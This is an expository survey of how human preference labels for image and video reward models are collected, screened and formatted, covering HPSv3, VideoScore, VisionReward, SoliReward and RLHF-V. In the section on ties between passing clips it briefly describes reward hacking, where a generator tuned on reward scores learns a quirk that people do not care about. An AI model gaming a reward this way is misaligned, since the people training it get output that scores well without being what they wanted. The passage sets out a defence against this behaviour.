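For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues hired 50 labellers and 7 checkers, none with special training in art. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images, and the checkers compared the rankings with their own. There was no pass mark, and applicants who often disagreed with the checkers could still get the job if they explained their choices well. 61% of applicants were hired.

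The written instructions were firmer and required annotators to choose the image with better looks and fidelity even if the other matched the prompt more closely. Under that rule, they should choose the professional-looking image with the cup on the wrong side of the book over the one with the melted handle. An annotator who would have chosen the other image but follows the rule gives a label that doesn't reflect their own preference. Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT remove artists' names and style words from the prompts, which made the prompts easier to judge but hid part of what the original user had asked for.

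Wu and colleagues reported how often two annotators agreed for each pair of image sources. Agreement was 93.1% when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65.2% when the other came from Stable Diffusion 2.0's predecessor, version 1.4. A dataset's average agreement therefore depends heavily on which models it compares.

### How HPSv3 selected annotators and pairs

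Ma and colleagues used a stricter procedure for HPDv3, the dataset behind the HPSv3 reward model. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images and reached a "convergence" of 80%. Convergence measures agreement more strictly than the share of pairs on which two people agree. For HPD v2, Ma and colleagues put convergence at 59.9%, while Wu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed 78.1% of the time.

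Applicants then judged 20 pairs drawn at random from the 600 and passed if they agreed with the artists on at least 16. The table shows the chance of passing for applicants who agree with the artists at different rates, assuming the 20 answers are independent.

| Applicant's rate of agreement with the artists' answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
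| 90% | 96% |

The test almost always excludes people who guess. It also excludes most careful people who agree with the artists only 70% of the time, perhaps because they care more about the prompt or less about composition. Some of the artists might have failed the test too, since they did not fully agree among themselves.

Between 9 and 19 of the successful applicants judged each pair. They were told to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together, not only the match between text and image. For training, Ma and colleagues kept pairs with a confidence of at least 95%, although they also mention a threshold of 90%.

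Confidence here differs from the share of votes. In one published example, 8 of 9 annotators (88.9%) chose the same image, and the pair received a confidence of 0.98. In another, 18 of 19 (94.7%) chose the same image, and the confidence was 0.95. The notes on both examples describe the votes as attempts to identify the synthetic image, although annotators were told to choose the image they preferred. The fastest vote in each took about one second, which may be enough to see an obvious difference but is hardly enough to read a long prompt and compare two images with it.

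Average convergence rose from 59.9% in HPD v2 to 76.5% in HPDv3, and Ma and colleagues present this as evidence of a better dataset. Two changes probably contributed to the rise, though neither would make an individual label more accurate. The entry test selects people who answer alike. HPDv3 also spans a much wider range of quality, from GLIDE and the first Stable Diffusion models to recent generators and the best real photographs, and people agree more readily when the images they compare differ greatly in quality.

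### What disappears with the contested pairs

A confidence threshold removes some pairs that annotators judged carelessly, but it also removes pairs on which careful people disagree, often because the choice involves a trade-off. If one image is both prettier and more faithful to the prompt, nearly everyone picks it and the pair stays in the dataset. Votes split when one image is prettier and the other more faithful, so the threshold removes those pairs. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs learns that beauty and faithfulness are both good, but gets little guidance on how to weigh one against the other.

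The threshold also distorts the strength of preferences. A vote of 95 to 5 corresponds to a Bradley–Terry margin of 2.9, so a model trained only on such pairs has no examples of small margins. Some moderate preferences pass by chance and then look stronger than they are. If 8 votes out of 9 are enough, as in the first published example, a pair on which people in general split 70–30 has about a 20% chance of passing and being recorded in the training data as a plain win.

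HPSv3 also needed a lot of annotation. Its training data includes about 652,000 pairs that passed the threshold, each with at least nine votes. That makes at least 5.9 million judgements, not counting votes on rejected pairs.

These pairs make up only 43% of the training data. Ma and colleagues added 350,000 random pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward and the 150,000 from Midjourney, none of which had to pass the vote. A filtering model selected the remaining 250,000 from HPD v2. The training data therefore mixes labels that nearly everyone supports with choices that a single user made for unknown reasons, and the loss treats both as one preferred and one rejected image.

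Ma and colleagues did not test HPSv3 with and without the threshold, but they trained the same kind of reward model on each older dataset separately, which shows how well one dataset's labels predict another's. The figures are the percentage of test pairs that the model ranks the same way people did.

| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
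| ImageReward (hired annotators) | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic (users) | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPD v2 (hired annotators) | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
| Full HPSv3 mixture | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Both models trained on hired annotators' labels are 6.2 points less accurate at predicting the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users than the model trained on users' choices. The model trained on users' choices does worst on ImageReward. The datasets also differ in their prompts and generators, which must explain part of the gap, so the gap is only suggestive evidence that users and hired annotators want different things. The model trained on the mixture does best on every test, which would be unlikely if the labels mostly contradicted one another, but the mixture also contains far more data.

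Results from Ma and colleagues point the same way. They used a loss that represents the model's uncertainty about each score. Compared with an ordinary ranking loss, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic, but only 0.6 on HPDv3 and 0.1 on HPD v2. Allowing for uncertainty seems to help most when each label is a single user's choice, as in Pick-a-Pic.

### Screening annotators for agreement

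*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports how much data such screening can remove. Virtual try-on systems generate an image of a person wearing a garment from separate photographs of the two. Crowd workers rated 62,688 such images, from 14 models, as unnatural, slightly unnatural but acceptable, or natural. Each worker received a questionnaire with 50 images. Workers also saw a reference photograph of somebody wearing the garment, because a pilot had shown that its length was hard to judge from a picture of the garment alone.

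Hirakawa and colleagues removed workers for any of three reasons:

- failing five test items with obvious answers
- giving the same rating to more than 80% of the images
- disagreeing with the majority on more than 60% of them

These rules cut the data from 1,149,144 ratings to 480,412. Discarding every questionnaire with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.4 or lower then left 431,800 ratings, 38% of the original number. Mean alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550.

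Much of that rise follows from the procedure. If we discard every questionnaire with an alpha of 0.4 or below, the mean of the rest has to exceed 0.4, whatever the ratings say about the images. Removing people who disagree with the majority raises agreement in the same automatic way. (Hirakawa and colleagues also say that 94.5% of the retained questionnaires exceeded 0.4, when their rule should leave none below it. The 0.550 may therefore describe the data before the last cut.)

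Agreement can rise while the labels stay wrong. Suppose the generator has altered the pattern on the shirt in 65% of the images. Seven workers in ten look only at the person's overall appearance and rate every image as natural. The other three notice the altered shirts and rate those images as unnatural. Two workers chosen at random agree on about 73% of ratings. The observant workers disagree with the majority on 65% of images, so the 60% rule removes them. Agreement then rises to 100%, but every altered shirt counts as natural, and the average score no longer reflects the objections of the workers who were removed.

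The 60% rule probably removes more guessers than dissenters. Someone who picks one of three ratings at random will disagree with the majority about two thirds of the time, and over 50 images the rule catches about four in five such people. It would remove a careful worker with unusual standards only if they differed from the majority on more than 30 of the 50 images. The items with obvious answers are even less likely to exclude dissenters, because they test attention rather than agreement with the majority's opinion. Dropping whole questionnaires is harder to justify once the inattentive workers have been removed, since low agreement may then mean only that the images were difficult.

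Testing whether screening improved the labels requires evidence that played no part in the screening. For some of their images, Hirakawa and colleagues have a real photograph of the same person in the same garment, which they use to calculate standard similarity measures. If the ratings they kept tracked closeness to that photograph better than the ratings they discarded, this would be evidence of accuracy, unlike a rise in alpha.

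Another approach is to keep the disagreement and train on it. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected about a million judgements of which image in a set of three was the odd one out. Each question named an aspect to compare, such as colour, pose or background, because a set that is ambiguous overall often has a clear answer once people know what to compare. Five people judged each combination of images and aspect, and could answer "can't tell". Wang and colleagues dropped a combination if three or more people gave that answer, and otherwise trained their model to predict how the remaining votes split. This separates questions that people cannot answer from questions on which they disagree. The study measured similarity rather than preference, but a reward model could learn from split votes in the same way.

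### Whose preference the label should record

When two people choose different images, one of the choices is usually called label noise. Whether it is noise depends on what the label should mean. If it should record what a particular user wanted, that user can choose carelessly, but other people's disagreement doesn't make the choice wrong. If it should record a judgement under written rules, the correct label is the one that follows the rules, and a majority can be wrong. If it should predict what most people would choose, 40% of the individual votes in a 60–40 split are wrong, even when everybody looked carefully and answered honestly.

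Differences in taste between individuals are large enough to measure. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, studied 631 Pick-a-Pic users who had each made more than 60 choices. They scored every image on 50 dimensions, which they derived from about 500 visual attributes such as art style, colour palette, composition and mood. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores:

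r_u(x, y) = λ_u · s(x, y)

where s(x, y) is the list of 50 scores for image y and prompt x, and λ_u is the list of weights for user u. Bai and colleagues fitted the weights to each user's choices with the Bradley–Terry model and tested them on 50 choices that they had held back. Personal weights predicted 77.1% of these choices, and a single set of weights for everyone predicted 69.5%. A quarter of the shared model's errors therefore disappeared once the model knew something about the person.

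This is good evidence that part of the disagreement in Pick-a-Pic is consistent taste, since random carelessness would not be predictable. The size of the effect is less certain. The app carries the winning image from one pair into the next, so if Bai and colleagues chose test pairs at random, many of them contain an image or prompt on which the model has already seen that user's choice. This overlap could help personal weights more than shared ones. Keeping all pairs from the test prompts out of training would remove the problem. The users also used the app more than most, and people who generate images often may have more settled tastes than occasional visitors.

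Bai and colleagues then used the personal rewards to steer an image generator. The steered images won 63.0% of comparisons with the generator's ordinary output, but GPT-5.5 judged them using a profile of each user's earlier choices, and none of the users saw the images.

*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives weaker evidence about how much real people's tastes differ. It also grouped Pick-a-Pic choices by user, but first removed images that clashed with broadly shared preferences, which would hide some of the most personal choices. Most of its data came from 50,153 simulated users, each an AI model with a list of likes and dislikes, so the researchers created the differences between these users.

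None of this shows whether people of the same country, age or profession have similar tastes. Pick-a-Pic doesn't record these details, and Wu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues describe their annotators only as totals for the whole team. Of Wu and colleagues' 57 contractors, 37 were between 25 and 35, and all were paid in Chinese yuan. Among Ma and colleagues' annotators, 89% were between 18 and 40. Each team's model, which it calls a human preference score, reflects the preferences of people like these, and how well it applies to older people or other cultures has not been measured.

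#### The case for one pooled preference

A pooled preference needs no information about the user, so it works for someone who has never made a choice. It also uses data efficiently, because everyone's votes help estimate the same scores. Wu and colleagues argue that although tastes vary, the average reflects a general tendency. Their figures for HPD v2 support this, since one annotator agreed with another on 78.1% of pairs but with the averaged ranking on 85.0%. Many faults, such as a sixth finger, bother almost everyone regardless of taste. A developer who has to release one model for everybody also needs some common standard.

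The average can still serve some people badly, and it may not describe a coherent preference. For example, three equally large groups of people might rank a photograph (P), a drawing (D) and a painting (T) differently. The first group ranks them P, D, T, the second D, T, P, and the third T, P, D. Two thirds of people then prefer the photograph to the drawing, two thirds the drawing to the painting, and two thirds the painting to the photograph. The majority preference is circular, even though each person's ranking is consistent. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three images the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is also what it would predict if nobody had any preference.

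*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites such cycles as a reason to abandon a single score for each image. Its method tunes a generator so that its images win more often against those of its previous version, and the paper reports better results than existing methods on Pick-a-Pic. These results support the training method but don't show that cycles are common in people's choices between images. In the chatbot votes that Xing analysed, a single set of scores lost very little information, so cycles may matter less in practice than in theory.

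#### The case for personal or group preferences

The strongest argument for using personal preferences is that Bai and colleagues report a gain in prediction, and that people use image generators to get images they themselves like. If a fifth of users prefer muted colours, a pooled model trained by majority gives all of them saturated ones. A later section covers experiments on how training treats such minorities. Group-level preferences would be a compromise that needs less data about each person, but they help only if the groups differ and a user's group is known. Pick-a-Pic and the annotator totals can't establish either condition.

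Personal models need dozens of choices from each user. Bai and colleagues warn that a list of someone's preferences may reveal sensitive information and that personalised images may reinforce biases. A model trained only on one person's clicks also can't separate that person's tastes from their bad habits.

The two approaches can be combined. Bai and colleagues write each user's weights as

λ_u = G + b_u

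where G is shared by everyone and b_u is the user's own deviation, which the fit keeps small unless the choices support it. One would expect this to help most when a user has made few choices. In fact it added 1.1 points for users with 21 to 30 training pairs and 0.7 for those with 31 to 60, but nothing for those with 11 to 20, compared with fitting each user's weights separately. The separate fits already pulled each user towards a common set of weights, which may explain the small gains.

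Training any such model requires knowing which choices came from the same person. Pick-a-Pic stores a user ID with every choice, so researchers were able to use it to study individual taste three years after its release. A dataset that combines 9 to 19 votes into one winner can't be used this way unless its builders also publish who cast each vote.

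## What video datasets show about annotation formats

Annotators sometimes disagree about a video only because one of them missed a fault. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames, and an object that vanishes for three of them is gone for an eighth of a second. Other faults don't appear in any single frame. For example, annotators have to follow a ball's motion from start to finish to tell whether it slows down as it rises.

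Annotators also need time to watch the clips. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), three people compared the clips in each of 182,000 pairs. If the average clip lasts five seconds, playing every pair once for each of its annotators takes about 1,500 hours.

A clip can also look good but show objects moving wrongly. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a realistic apple that leaves its branch and accelerates upwards. In the study, people scored generated clips from 1 to 5 on several qualities. For scenes that test everyday knowledge of the world, clips from the generator Wan2.2-14B averaged 2.8 for looks and 1.8 for whether events unfolded correctly. Seedance 2.0, the generator with the highest overall score, had a smaller gap, with averages of 4.3 and 3.9.

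### One pair of clips in four formats

Suppose the prompt is "a waiter pours water into a glass". Clip A is sharp and well lit, but the water in the glass never rises, and the jug's handle vanishes for three frames. Clip B is less sharp and slightly shaky, but the glass fills as it should. The table shows what an annotator who notices all this might record.

| Format | Record for this pair | What the record leaves out |
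|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | B is better | Why B won, and by how much |
| Scores from 1 to 3 | A: looks 3, motion 1. B: looks 2, motion 3 | Differences between clips with the same score |
| A choice for each quality | A looks better, B moves better, both match the prompt equally well | How much each quality matters |
| Yes/no checklist | A: sharp, but the glass doesn't fill. B: not sharp, but the glass fills | Anything that no question covers |

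An annotator who cares mostly about looks would choose A overall, and so would one who never noticed the water. A developer couldn't tell from the label whether the choice reflected taste or an oversight. The other formats include a direct question about motion, which at least reminds annotators to look at it.

### Scores on a scale

For *VideoScore*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) hired 20 raters, most of them graduate students, to score 33,600 generated clips of one to three seconds. They rated each clip 1 (bad), 2 (average) or 3 (good) on visual quality, temporal consistency, amount of motion, match to the prompt, and factual consistency (agreement with common sense and known facts). Each rater handled 1,000 to 2,000 clips, enough for only about one rater per clip.

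With a single rater, a clip's score depends on that person's standards. In random checks, He and colleagues found several raters who were too lenient, and corrected them. Leniency does less harm in a comparison, because a lenient annotator judges both clips generously. The team also showed raters every clip at eight frames per second, so that differences in frame rate would not affect judgements of consistency. Converting a clip from 24 frames per second drops two frames in three, which removes some of the briefest faults.

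Before the main work, the raters scored trial batches of 30 and 100 clips. He and colleagues describe the raters' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) as around 0.4 or 0.5, which they considered sufficient to proceed. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, cite a kappa below 0.1 in the second trial and blame the vague boundaries between neighbouring scores. He and colleagues' paper gives a kappa that low for two of the five qualities.

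| Quality (trial of 100 clips) | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 78.7% | 0.088 | 77% |
| Temporal consistency | 69.9% | 0.562 | 31% |
| Amount of motion | 91.3% | 0.565 | 80% |
| Match to the prompt | 57.0% | 0.125 | 51% |
| Factual consistency | 72.7% | −0.089 | 75% |

The last column comes from solving the kappa formula for chance agreement. It is approximate, since chance agreement can't fall below 33% with three possible scores.

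Raters agreed more often about visual quality than about temporal consistency, but kappa was far lower for visual quality, probably because nearly nine in ten of its scores were the same. The batch therefore can't show whether raters could tell a sharp clip from a blurry one. Vague boundaries between scores may also have contributed, but raters used the same three-point scale for temporal consistency and reached a kappa of 0.56. The second trial is therefore weak evidence against scales in general, although it gave He and colleagues little reason to trust the scores for visual quality or factual consistency.

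### Separate choices for looks, motion and text

The dataset from Liu and colleagues has 182,000 pairs of clips, covering 16,000 prompts and 12 generators. Three annotators compared each pair on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment, choosing the better clip or a tie on each. Under the guidelines, annotators counted faults visible in a single frame under visual quality and faults visible only over time under motion quality. If the three disagreed, a reviewer settled the label.

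Many pairs end in a tie on at least one quality, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties. Liu and colleagues used an extension with a parameter θ, where the margin is A's score minus B's:

P(A better) = σ(margin − log θ)

P(B better) = σ(−margin − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A better) − P(B better)

When the tie parameter θ is 5, two clips with equal scores have a 67% chance of a tie, and a clip that scores 4 points higher than the other has a 92% chance of winning. Modeling ties this way raised the reward model's accuracy on visual quality, with ties counted, from 52.3% to 60.5%.

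The same annotators also scored each clip from 1 to 5, so the team could train one reward model on choices and another on scores. On a separate set of newer clips, the model trained on choices agreed with people's overall preferences 72.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the model trained on scores. The gap was largest for motion (73.5% compared with 65.6%) and almost zero for text alignment. Liu and colleagues explain that annotators can often see a small difference between two clips that they would give the same score.

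The test somewhat favours the model trained on choices, because the test labels are also choices. The loss may also account for some of the gap, since one model learned to rank pairs and the other to predict a score. Turning the scores into pairs and training both models with the ranking loss would separate the effect of the loss from that of the annotation format.

Separate labels also show when improving one quality makes another worse. Liu and colleagues steered a generator towards higher predicted scores and compared its clips with the generator's ordinary output, using their reward model as the judge. When they steered for visual quality and motion alone, the new clips won 93% of comparisons on motion but only 27% on text alignment. When they steered for text alignment alone, the clips won 46% on motion and 70% on text alignment. Someone still has to decide how much each quality counts,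 and Liu and colleagues weighted all three equally when they tuned a generator on them together.

### Checklists

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, divided preferences about video into 64 yes/no questions. Annotators answered them for 33,000 clips, including 3,000 real videos, which produced about 2 million answers, or roughly one per question and clip. A vision-language model then learned to answer the same questions. Its answers determine a clip's score:

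score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₆₄a₆₄

where each a is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each w is the weight of that question. Suppose the question about sharpness has a weight of 0.5 and the one about the water 0.8. If all other answers are the same, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.8, and the Bradley–Terry model gives B a 57% chance of winning. Anyone who disagrees with this trade-off can see which weight to change.

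Xu and colleagues fitted the checklist's weights to 1,795 pairs of clips that people had compared overall, so the method still depends on overall comparisons to determine how much each question matters. There were only about 28 pairs per weight, and related questions will often have the same answer, which makes their individual weights hard to estimate.

Annotators gave consistent answers for video 89.3% of the time, a raw figure that doesn't correct for chance agreement. It would correspond to a kappa of 0.79 if half the answers to each question were yes, but only 0.41 if 90% were. The answers were uneven enough that Xu and colleagues rebalanced them before training.

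The checklist can also raise measured agreement by splitting one judgment into several answers. The team broke down the graded options for each aspect of a clip into yes/no questions. Suppose sharpness has five grades, and one annotator chooses the third while another chooses the fourth. On a five-point scale, their agreement is 0%. If they instead answer whether the clip reaches the second, third, fourth and fifth grades, they agree on three of the four answers, or 75%.

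When Xu and colleagues use their scores to tune a generator, they keep a pair only if one clip is at least as good as the other on every dimension. They would drop the waiter pair, since clip A looks better and clip B moves better. The remaining pairs contain little information about trade-offs, as with HPSv3's screening of image votes.

### Pass or fail

Lian and colleagues object to all these formats. They argue that a comparison makes annotators choose arbitrarily when two clips are about equally good. A tie option doesn't solve this, because people differ on how close two clips must be to count as tied. Scales force borderline clips into one score or another. They accept that checklists produce consistent answers, but say that a weighted sum of yes/no answers can't rank clips finely.

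Their alternative is to show annotators one clip at a time and ask for a pass or fail on each of three criteria: physical plausibility, absence of deformed subjects, and match to the prompt. They collected these labels for 250,000 training clips. For each criterion, they treat every clip that passed as better than every clip that failed, even when the prompts differ. Clip A would fail on physical plausibility, so it could rank below a clip of a dog running on a beach that passed.

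Labeling clips pass or fail requires much less viewing than comparing them in pairs. The 108,000 clips in the set from Liu and colleagues each appear in 3.4 pairs on average, whereas an annotator needs to watch a clip only once to pass or fail it. If 60 of 100 clips pass and 40 fail, those 100 labels yield 2,400 possible pairs. However, one wrong label can affect many pairs, since a bad clip that passes by mistake is ranked above all 40 clips that failed.

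To compare the two formats, five annotators labelled some of the same data both ways.

| Format | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, one clip | 77.3% | 0.49 | 55% |
| Comparison of two clips | 54.7% | 0.35 | 30% |

The 23-point gap in raw agreement exaggerates the difference, because annotators match by chance more often when a question has only two answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still higher for pass or fail. But the two formats measure different things. If every annotator passes two clips, their labels agree perfectly without showing which clip is better.

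The format's main advantage is that it rarely creates reversed pairs, which favour the worse clip. If mistakes are random and equally common for good and bad clips, 77.3% agreement means that each label is right about 87% of the time. If half the clips should pass, about 75% of the pairs that combine a passed clip with a failed one are correct, and fewer than 2% are reversed. The other 23% contain two clips that should have received the same label. These pairs teach the reward model a difference that doesn't exist, but they don't favour the worse clip.

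Pairing clips from different prompts could teach a reward model to prefer some subjects over others, such as landscapes over gymnasts, because landscapes probably pass a test of physical plausibility more often. Lian and colleagues found no sign of harm in overall accuracy. On clips from other generators, accuracy for physics and deformity was 79.5% with pairs from different prompts and 79.2% with pairs from the same prompt. Pairing across prompts also lets them use prompts for which they have only one clip.

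#### Ties between clips that passed

A reward model trained only on passes against fails is free to give some passing clips much higher scores than others. A generator tuned on those scores may then learn whatever quirk the top clips share, even if people don't care about it. This is called reward hacking. To discourage it, Lian and colleagues added pairs of clips that both passed, with the loss

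tie loss = −½ log σ(margin) − ½ log σ(−margin)

This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 2.02 when they differ by 4, so minimizing it pulls the scores of passing clips together. They don't treat two failed clips as a tie, because one may be far worse than the other. They also advise against ties for any quality where a pass only means "good enough", since one passing clip may still be clearly better than another.

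They tested this by tuning the generator HunyuanVideo and automatically scoring whether people's bodies, clothes and identities stayed intact. The score was 0.843 before tuning. It rose to 0.869 with a reward model trained without ties, and to 0.900 when they added pairs of passing clips as ties. A method that also counted pairs of failed clips as ties reached only 0.870. The three reward models differed in accuracy by less than one point, so accuracy would have been a poor guide to which one to use.

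Tuning with the motion score from Liu and colleagues gave 0.870. The SoliReward version even scored higher on that motion score than the generator tuned to maximise it. These results are encouraging, but they come from automatic measures rather than people's judgements of the tuned clips.

The accuracy of SoliReward's final reward model is harder to interpret because the two test sets use SoliReward's own pass/fail criteria, which the competing models were not trained on. The model reached 80.1% on physics and deformity in clips from newer generators, compared with 71.6% for the best competing model. On matching the prompt, it reached 60.3%, about the same as the best competing model.

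Lian and colleagues also didn't train a reward model on ordinary comparisons of the same clips, so they showed that pass/fail labels are more consistent but not that they make better training data. With the same pass/fail labels, a model they trained to rank pairs reached 78.5%, while one they trained to predict pass or fail reached 76.0%. Liu and colleagues found an overall gap of about the same size between choices and scores, so it is more plausible that their result came partly from the training loss.

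### Quality control in 2026

For two datasets from 2026, annotators scored single clips, and these scores were then used to form pairs. Both scoring processes were designed to get annotators to use the scale in the same way.

For *Reward Lightning*, a method for generating video in very few steps, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had five professional annotators score clips from 1 to 3. The total for a clip is

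total = 2 × match to the prompt + 2 × motion + visual quality

and the higher total wins unless the difference is 1 or less, which counts as a tie. In the waiter example, A might score 3, 1 and 3, for a total of 11, while B scores 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 14. A one-point difference in looks alone makes a tie, but a one-point difference in motion decides the pair.

The annotators first scored a pilot batch of 200 pairs, discussed their disagreements, and repeated this until their agreement stabilized. During the main work, 5% of the pairs were hidden tests, and the team discarded all data from anyone who failed them. On 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, kappa was 0.68.

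Hidden tests must include brief faults to catch annotators who watch the video but miss such faults. Because calibration teaches annotators a common standard, the kappa measures how consistently they apply it, not whether other viewers share it.

The kappa also covers only part of the dataset. The five annotators labelled 30,000 of its 64,390 pairs, and another 17,390 came from VisionReward. The rest were labelled automatically. In 12,000 pairs, a real video is preferred over a generated one, and in 5,000, a clip generated in many steps is preferred over one generated in a few.

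WorldRewardBench, the preference set that accompanies WorldReasonBench, focuses on whether events unfold correctly. Wu and colleagues gave fifteen annotators an hour of training and showed them a starting image, a prompt and eight anonymous clips. Annotators watched each clip in full, could replay it, and scored it from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues told them to treat correct events as the main criterion and not to reward a clip for looking good when its events were wrong. The total score weights events at 40%, consistency over time at 30% and appearance at 30%.

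At least two people scored every clip. If two scores differed by more than 1, or three scores spanned more than 2, more annotators scored the clip until it had at least four ratings. The team averaged the ratings and didn't discard any merely because they disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for events, 0.65 for consistency, 0.65 for appearance and 0.74 for the total score.

The WorldRewardBench annotators agreed more on whether events were correct than on how the videos looked, whereas raters in the second VideoScore trial agreed no more than chance would predict on factual consistency. A more specific question may have helped the WorldRewardBench annotators, since the starting image and prompt largely determine what should happen next. But the two results are only loosely comparable, because WorldRewardBench includes both very weak and very strong generators and its alpha treats a one-point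 difference as a minor disagreement.

Even with careful scoring, the weights can produce a winner that the instructions seem to rule out. Suppose annotators give B 4 for events, 3 for consistency and 2 for looks, for a total of 3.1. They give A 1 for events, because the water in its glass never rises, and 5 for looks. If they notice that the handle vanishes for an eighth of a second and give A 3 for consistency, its total is 2.8 and B wins. If they miss this and give A 5 for consistency, its total is 3.4 and A wins.

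### How labels age

Video generators now make longer and sharper clips than those available when annotators labelled older datasets. Liu and colleagues argue that reward models trained on old clips may miss fine detail and long-range motion, and may penalise glitches that newer generators seldom produce. They tested four reward models on pairs of older clips, mostly at low resolution, and on pairs of newer ones. The table shows results for three, and the fourth, LiFT, scored below 60% on both sets. The figures exclude ties, and guessing would score 50%.

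| Reward model | Labels used for training | Older clips, 2–2.5 seconds | Newer clips, 4–6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | Scores for clips of 1–3 seconds | 71.7% | 50.2% |
| VisionReward | Checklists, plus 1,795 comparisons | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| VideoReward, from Liu and colleagues | Choices on three qualities, for clips of 3–6 seconds | 72.9% | 73.6% |

VideoScore went from nearly matching the other two models in the table to doing no better than chance. Some of this drop may be due to who did the labeling, since the older test uses votes from visitors to a public website and the newer one uses hired annotators. VideoReward performed steadily on both tests, and its training data included clips from six older generators. But Liu and colleagues used only its text-alignment score on the older clips, because those clips looked and moved so differently from most of its training data.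 Labels for newer clips may therefore also be a poor guide to older ones.

Old labels can remain useful. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, VideoScore was right 67.1% of the time about physics and deformity in clips from even newer generators, including Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0. Those tests cover faults serious enough to fail a clip, while many pairs in the other benchmark probably differ only slightly. A reward model trained on old clips may still detect severe faults, such as a melting face, even if it can no longer rank two good clips.

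The annotation format probably affects how long labels stay useful, although none of these studies tested this. A score of "good" reflects what raters expected of a generator at the time, and they might rate the same clip only average a year later. A judgement that B is better than A doesn't become outdated in this way, but a comparison of two blurry clips is weak evidence of how people choose between two sharp ones. Pass/fail labels should stay useful longest when the criterion is concrete, such as whether the glass fills.

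Developers can also mix old and new labels. Cheng and colleagues kept the VisionReward pairs to stop their reward model from fitting only the generator they wanted to tune. They added the 5,000 pairs with few-step clips because their method produces clips in one to four steps. These clips are often badly blurred at first, and polished clips alone would not have trained the reward model to judge them.

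## What human annotation of answers about images costs and yields

A vision-language model's answer can read well and still contradict the image. Suppose one answer to the question about the kayaker uses four polished sentences to describe the jacket, the paddle, the weather and a red helmet that isn't in the photograph, and the other just says "a yellow jacket". An annotator who doesn't check the answers against the photograph will probably prefer the longer one, and a model tuned on that choice learns to describe objects that aren't there. To label the pair properly, the annotator has to compare every claim with the photograph.

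For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) had graduate students compare long image descriptions. They told the students to penalise hallucinations strictly, ignore style, and mark down a description that was noticeably too long if the two were otherwise similar. The students made 6,522 comparisons at an average of 142 seconds each, or about 257 hours of work. When different students judged the same 400 pairs, they agreed 78% of the time. Cheng and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to different views about which parts of an image deserve emphasis. They had originally asked for scores from 1 to 5, but dropped them because annotators used them inconsistently.

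People disagree even on the narrower question of whether an answer contains any error. For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), Mickus, Savelli and colleagues paid annotators about €15 an hour to mark the false parts of answers from five recent vision-language models, with three people checking each answer. On randomly chosen answers, chance-corrected agreement about whether there was an error was 0.41. The correction treats "error" and "no error" as equally likely, so two annotators disagreed on about 30% of these answers. Some cases depend on what counts as support. Under the guidelines, "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, but "a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

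### Correcting answers instead of ranking them

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) introduced LLaVA-RLHF and, with it, the first sizeable set of human preferences for vision-language models. Crowd workers compared 10,000 pairs of answers, using a template that distinguished merely less helpful answers from those that contradicted the image. However, a single reward model then learned helpfulness and consistency with the image together. A choice between two long answers also doesn't show which words were wrong.

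For M-HalDetect, a set of about 16,000 annotations, Gunjal and colleagues had people mark the inaccurate parts of answers, and then trained a model to avoid them. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, objected that this doesn't show the model what would have been right, so they asked annotators to rewrite the wrong segments instead. The 1,400 answers came from Muffin, the vision-language model they wanted to improve. After correction, the answers averaged 64.4 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

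The corrected answer becomes the preferred output, and the original becomes the rejected one. For example, "a yellow jacket and a red helmet" might become "a yellow jacket and no helmet". A vision-language model computes the probability of an answer token by token, so the shared opening, "a yellow jacket and", contributes equally to both sides of the DPO loss and cancels. Text after the correction nearly cancels, since it follows almost the same words. The loss therefore depends mostly on the difference between "a red helmet" and "no helmet". When the two answers are written separately, the loss also includes every difference in length, wording and tone, and the model needs many more pairs to learn which differences mattered.

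Yu and colleagues strengthened this effect by giving corrected pieces five times the weight of unchanged ones. If 8 of an answer's 64 pieces are corrected, their share of the total weight rises from 12.5% to 42%.

The share of image descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2% on Object HalBench, which compares descriptions with a list of the objects in each image. In a smaller test, people checked 146 answers for errors of all kinds. RLHF-V also included training on VQAv2, an older set of short questions and human answers about images, and the table shows the effect of that training separately.

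| Answers with a hallucination about | Muffin | After VQAv2 training only | Full RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% |
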